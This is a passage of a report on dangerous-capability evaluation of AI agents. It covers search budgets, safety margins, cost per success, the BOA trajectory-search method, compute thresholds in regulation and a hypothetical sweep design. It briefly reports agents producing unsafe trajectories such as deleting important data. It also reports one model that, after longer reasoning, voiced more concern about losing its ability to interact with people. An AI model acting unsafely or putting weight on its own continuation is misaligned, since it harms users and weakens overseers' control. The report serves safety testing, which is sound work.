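For the hypothetical model, increasing the budget tenfold means 3.3 doublings, which add about 18 percentage points to its success rate. A developer who considers 50% success unacceptable should therefore add safeguards when the model reaches 32% at the original budget. The developer can't reuse this 18-point margin for the next model, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

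Barnett and Thiergart would object that no margin of this kind establishes an upper bound. In their GPT-4 Turbo example, most of the gain came from better software around the model, and a margin based on the first agent's token curve does not cover that kind of gain.

Developers could try to cover new techniques as well. Davidson and colleagues estimated that some techniques improve a model as much as twentyfold training compute would. Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting inference compute into training compute:

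effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A twentyfold increase in training compute is 1.3 orders of magnitude. This is equivalent to 1.3 / 0.7 = 1.9 orders of magnitude of inference compute, or a budget about 70 times larger. An evaluator who normally allows 50 million tokens per run would need about 3.6 billion, costing roughly $720. The evaluator could afford this for a few important tasks but not for a whole test suite. The conversion also fails once the scaffold reaches a plateau, because a better technique can still improve results when extra search cannot.

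The best defence of the inability argument is that the developer only has to prove that likely attackers won't get past the margin before the next test, not that the model will never cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse. METR's 2024 protocol uses a similar standard for when a team can stop improving its agent.

Developers can test this claim by giving a second team the same model, a few weeks and a larger budget, then measuring how much the scores rise. If they rise by 25 points, a margin of 18 is too small. The argument is much weaker for a model with published weights, because people can keep improving agents based on it for years.

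### Discounting gains that need favourable conditions

A test can also exaggerate the danger. An agent that gets 25 attempts in a resettable environment, and a program that checks each answer, has help that its users might not be able to provide. McFadyen and colleagues caution that correctness feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or checking a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended questions that call for expert judgement. Measured performance may therefore keep rising at budgets that nobody could use in practice.

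Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for judging agents by their cost per success. Suppose one agent succeeds in 2% of attempts at $10 each, and another in 40% of attempts at $400 each. The first costs $500 per success and the second costs $1,000. An attacker who can retry freely or choose among many targets should prefer the first agent, but one who gets a single chance should pay for the second, which is twenty times as likely to succeed.

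Cost per success can make a model look either safer or more dangerous. Irregular proposed it because a low success rate can hide an attack that is quite affordable. The measure also depends on the attacker being able to retry without consequences, so it is misleading when a failed attempt would alert the target.

In some harmful tasks, such as crashing a program, an attacker can see whether each attempt worked. Repeated attempts and feedback are then part of the real threat, so discounting every gain from search would go too far.

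Evaluators should therefore decide about feedback and resets separately for each kind of task. Where checking an answer is possible but expensive, they can count the cost against the search budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents with feedback needed about 13 answers to get most of their gain. If checking each answer took a $500 laboratory test, 13 checks would cost $6,500, not counting tokens. An attacker with $1,000 could afford only two, so the evaluator would give the agent feedback on only two answers.

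### What a search can find and what an agent is likely to do

Heavy sampling can uncover behaviour that an ordinary user would almost never see. Whether that matters depends on the risk. An evaluator worried about a determined attacker wants to know what behaviour the model can produce at all, while a company deploying an agent also needs to know how often that behaviour will occur.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to study both. It covers unsafe behaviour, such as deleting important data, and notes that most tests run an agent only once or a few times per task. Its program, BOA, instead searches the tree of trajectories that the agent could produce with its normal sampling settings. A language model judges whether the trajectories are unsafe, and the search concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous.

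The search needs a limit on how unlikely a trajectory may be. A fixed cutoff would not work because any particular text becomes less probable as it gets longer. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, a given trajectory of 100 tokens would have a probability of only 0.003%. BOA therefore uses a cutoff that depends on the length n:

τ(n) = ε · L_n.

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens in the agent's trajectories, and ε is the likelihood budget. With ε = 0.01, the search keeps trajectories that are at least a hundredth as probable as a typical one of the same length. A smaller ε represents a more persistent searcher.

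An unsafe trajectory found in this way proves that the agent can produce it. The paper calls it a witness. The safety score is meant to show how likely the agent is to behave safely:

safety score = probability of the safe trajectories above the cutoff / probability of all trajectories above the cutoff.

For example, an agent scores 0.9999 if it acts unsafely in one run out of 10,000 and all its trajectories are above the cutoff. One user would probably never see the unsafe behaviour, but someone who ran the agent 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

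Lin and colleagues tried BOA on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 72 prompts from an existing safety benchmark. On some of these prompts, all four models had behaved safely when they always took the most likely next token. With BOA, the largest model's average safety score on those prompts was 0.88, so the search found unsafe trajectories that the standard test had missed. Searches averaged two to six minutes per prompt, depending on the model.

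The description of the experiments defines the 0.88 score as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe, although the formula weights trajectories by probability. The two measures can differ greatly because the search is directed towards unsafe branches. If it explored 100 trajectories and 12 were unsafe, the fraction would be 0.88 even if those 12 had a combined probability of one in a million. The score therefore does not mean that the model would act unsafely 12% of the time. The witnesses are good evidence of what these models can do, provided the judge was right about them, but the scores are much weaker evidence of what the models are likely to do.

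Evaluators could use the same distinction in capability tests by replacing the judge with a verifier. The search would show whether the agent can produce a successful attack, and the probability of that attack would show roughly how many ordinary attempts the agent would need. Outside testers could do this only if the developer gave them the model's token probabilities.

An agent's likely behaviour can also change with the budget. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, some models that seem aligned after short reasoning may behave worse after longer reasoning, although most were stable in the safety tests. With longer reasoning, one model expressed more concern about losing its ability to interact with people. Evaluators who measure behaviour should therefore test both short and long reasoning, since the largest budget may not show an agent's typical or worst behaviour.

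### Rules based on training compute

Search budgets also matter for laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and a Californian law uses 10²⁶. These thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few powerful models, but they do not count the compute used to run a model.

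Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. His rule of thumb gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which he evidently rounds up. Each tenfold increase in inference may be worth anything from a threefold to a tenfold increase in training, so the model could perform like one trained with anywhere from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Ord acknowledges that its performance might also plateau before reaching that level.

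In the version from early 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". By October he had softened this, saying only that inference scaling complicates the use of thresholds. He gives two main reasons to keep them: models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training.

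Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward because the law would then depend on how someone uses a model, whereas the present rules apply to the model itself. Ord considers a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but notes that this would blur a clear rule. Regulators could also rely more on capability evaluations that assume large inference budgets. He thinks the EU's AI Act would allow this but the Californian law would not.

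*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar position in more recent literature, that training compute is useful for a first screening but regulation can't rely on it alone. If regulators move toward capability tests, the search budget will partly determine which models the law covers. With a small budget, the model in Ord's example could escape coverage a second time.

### An illustrative sweep

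This example design uses hypothetical numbers. An evaluator has 60 resettable security tasks with a verifier and wants to know whether a model has reached a danger threshold of 40% success per attempt. The developer set this threshold before the test. Tokens again cost $0.20 per million, so a run that uses the full 64-million-token limit costs $12.80.

| What varies | Settings | Tasks | New runs |
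|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million | 60 | 480 |
| Number of attempts | 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 60 | None (same runs) |
| Beam width | 2 and 4, with the same total tokens | 20 | 160 |
| Correctness feedback | Withheld | 20 | 80 |

The evaluator runs each task eight times at the full limit, without telling the agent the limit. These 480 runs give results for all seven token budgets. Each budget is double the previous one because gains tend to come with each doubling, and evenly spaced budgets would leave very few points at the low end of the curve.

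The evaluator can use the same runs to measure the value of repeated attempts and to compare different ways to use 64 million tokens: one run of 64 million, two of 32 million, four of 16 million or eight of 8 million. Beam search and withheld feedback need new runs, so the evaluator tests them on only 20 tasks, with four runs for each setting. The 720 runs cost at most $9,216.

The evaluator then needs a rule for when to stop raising the limit. McFadyen and colleagues' test for a flat curve is too strict here, since two late successes in 480 runs would count as a rise. Instead, the evaluator stops if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the gain from the last doubling is below 2 percentage points. If the runs were independent, four late successes would put the upper end at 1.9 points and five at 2.2. Runs on the same task are not independent, so the evaluator should calculate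 the interval by resampling whole tasks. The evaluator also stops if the success rate passes 40%, because more search could not reverse that result.

Suppose the success rate rises from 29% at 32 million tokens to 34% at 64 million. The last doubling adds 24 successes, so the curve is still rising. Of the 317 failed runs, 150 hit the token limit and 167 end for other reasons.

The report should give the 34% as a lower bound, along with the 5-point gain from the last doubling and the number of runs that hit the limit. It can also include a clearly marked projection that success will exceed the threshold, reaching 44% at 256 million tokens, if the trend continues.

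If the scaffold saved the state of the 150 unfinished runs, the evaluator can check this projection by extending them to 256 million tokens, which would cost at most $5,760. The success rate would pass the threshold if 29 of them succeeded and match the projection if 48 did. Even if all 150 succeeded, the overall success rate would be only 65%, because the token limit did not cause the other failures.

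If there is no money or time for the extension, the developer should treat the model as having reached the threshold, since the best available estimate is that it would do so with a larger budget. The evaluator should also read the transcripts of the 167 runs that ended early, because a better scaffold might have let some of them continue.
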